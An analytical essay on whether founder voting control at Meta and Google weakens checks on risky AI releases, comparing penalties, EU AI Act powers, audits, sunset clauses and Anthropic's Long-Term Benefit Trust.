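In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy, in a case that also arose from Cambridge Analytica. AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports that the state had argued Meta would change only if its share price suffered, but the shares traded 2 per cent higher after the ruling. Investors may have expected a larger penalty, since the judge had calculated more than $219 billion before reducing it, according to Business Today's *Meta faces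 $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026). Meta plans to appeal.

Voting control changes how a penalty affects the person in charge. Let q be the chance that a company has to pay a penalty F, s the chief executive's stake, d the chance that the board then dismisses him, and J what dismissal would cost him. A purely self-interested chief executive who would gain b from a reckless decision is deterred when

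q × (s × F + d × J) > b.

Zuckerberg's chance of being dismissed, d, is close to zero, but if Meta pays the $25 billion, he bears about $3.4 billion of it through his shares. A hired chief executive with 0.05 per cent of the shares would lose only $12.5 million, plus perhaps an expected $150 million if he had an even chance of losing a job worth $300 million to him. Zuckerberg would lose far more money, but only about 1.4 per cent of a $240 billion fortune, and he would still be in charge of the next decision.

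Boeing's board, which had more power than Facebook's, dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, nine months after the second fatal crash of a 737 Max. The directors later agreed to pay $237.5 million to settle a suit over their oversight. Facebook's directors kept Zuckerberg after the company's $5 billion settlement with the FTC, and no one else could have removed him.

European regulators can intervene earlier. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide revenue would be more than $6 billion for Meta. These powers cover models that Meta and Google offer in Europe, whether or not the company has signed the voluntary code.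 But an order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and a company can avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026, describes an Illinois law requiring audits of frontier developers. Meta and Google both build the kind of model the law targets. Outsiders would learn more from an audit than from a company's own safety report, provided the auditor is free to criticise. Whether an audit could prevent a release depends on what officials do with the findings.

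Meta and Google both signed the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The committee's members would need the founders' votes to stay on the board, and an auditor who found a problem would have no authority to stop a release. The accord would help most if the auditor could report to a regulator, as the auditor in the child-safety settlement can.

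Elected officials may also choose not to use their powers. The Trump administration exempted open-weight models from its voluntary tests. According to Larson, Mekelburg and Fearn in *Meta's $25 bn penalty marks a massive win*, New Mexico won its judgment only because its attorney general went to trial after almost every other state had settled for far less.

### Whether shareholders ever protected anyone else

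Defenders of founder control can answer that shareholders were never much of a check on harm to other people. Investors buy shares to make money, and Delaware law does not require directors to consider anyone else's losses for their own sake. In a 2024 case, the shareholder activist James McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its products did to the wider economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The judge dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company (Bainbridge, 2024, *Some Preliminary Thoughts About VC Laster's New Delaware Chancery Court Opinion*).

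McRitchie's economic point is still a good one. Suppose a Meta product earns $10 billion but costs the rest of the economy $50 billion, of which other listed companies bear 30 per cent, or $15 billion. An investor who owns only Meta shares gains, but one who owns the same small fraction of every listed company loses, because her other holdings fall by more than her Meta shares rise. Zuckerberg, whose fortune is mostly in Meta, is in the first position, and large index funds are in the second. Equal voting would give more power to investors with a financial reason to care about some of the harm.

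Outside shareholders have rarely acted as a check. In 2026, most outside votes at Meta opposed even a proposal for a report on AI data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years before the settlement with the states. The activists identified a real danger early, but in 2025 most outside votes opposed a proposal for a report on deepfakes in child exploitation, so it would have failed even with one vote per share.

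This reply is convincing for a single release decision, when shareholders usually know little and have mainly financial reasons to object. It is weaker after an accident, when everyone knows what happened and it is costing the company money. Investors who had never thought about AI safety might then want a different chief executive for purely financial reasons, as Boeing's directors did. At Meta, those investors could ask Zuckerberg to leave but could not force him out.

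### Sunset clauses

Restoring shareholders' power to replace the board would require ending super-voting rights. If the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends had applied from each company's listing, Google's founders would have lost their extra votes in 2011, before Google bought DeepMind. Facebook's founders would have lost theirs in 2019, before the company turned to the metaverse or released Llama.

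Even with one vote per share, Zuckerberg would have been a powerful shareholder. At the turnout of May 2026, he would have had about 16 per cent of the votes cast and would have needed roughly 40 per cent of the rest to win a contested election. The investors who bid up Meta's shares in July 2025 would probably have given him those votes.

An event-based sunset, like the one Meta's special committee proposed for Zuckerberg's death, disability or departure, prevents control from passing to an heir or chosen successor. It does not affect any decision the founder makes while he is in charge.

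An ownership-based sunset applies when the founder's stake becomes too small. Meta's committee wanted one set at half of Zuckerberg's holding, or about 6.7 per cent of the company at its current size. With a stake that small, he could rationally accept a loss to Meta of up to $15 billion in return for a $1 billion personal benefit. A 10 per cent minimum would lower that limit to $10 billion. The higher minimum would protect the company's money better than it protects the public, because owning more of Meta doesn't increase his share of losses that fall on people outside the company.

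Suppose that Meta's next model fails a test for biological risk and Zuckerberg wants to publish the weights in a month.

| Remedy | Who could stop him | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year sunset | Directors who answer to all shareholders | They might object if the legal risk were large, but shareholders would learn too late to vote |
| Event-based sunset | Nobody new while he stays | No change |
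| Ownership-based sunset | Nobody new while he keeps enough shares | He would take somewhat more account of Meta's losses |
| Separate safety authority | Directors whom he cannot remove | They could order a delay before the release, if they knew about the test |

A time-based sunset might even make the release more likely. Directors who feared losing their seats might decide that investors cared more about catching up with OpenAI than about a risk whose consequences Meta might never have to bear.

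### A separate safety authority

Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Directors of an ordinary company have no such obligation, as McRitchie's case confirmed. The public cannot sue to enforce the obligation, though, because Delaware allows only shareholders with a large enough holding to do so.

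Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power because it owns one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, but the directors it elects could.

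Anthropic still has founder control. Another special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to cast those votes, so no single person has Zuckerberg's power. Two of the seven, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are siblings. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the president also sits on the committee that helps choose directors, which Nasdaq permits because the trust controls the board.

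At Anthropic, the board receives reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. If a report described a failed biological test, directors elected by the trust could order more work before the release, and the founders could not vote them out. The directors could still fail to act, because they depend on staff for accurate reports, may come to share the managers' optimism, and know that a delay could help a competitor. Trustees with no shares may ignore the share price, but outsiders have little power over trustees who do their job badly. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped a release against the founders' wishes.

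Meta could create a similar trust by amending its charter to let the trust elect seven of its twelve directors, a majority. Delaware law would normally require the trust's consent to remove its special rights, so Zuckerberg could not abolish it alone. But the amendment would need his vote, and it would give directors he had not chosen the power to dismiss him. He refused much milder limits in 2026.

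A narrower version would let him keep his job security but give the trust's directors a veto over releases above a certain risk level. He promised Meta's independent directors a similar role in August 2026, but he can vote those directors out.
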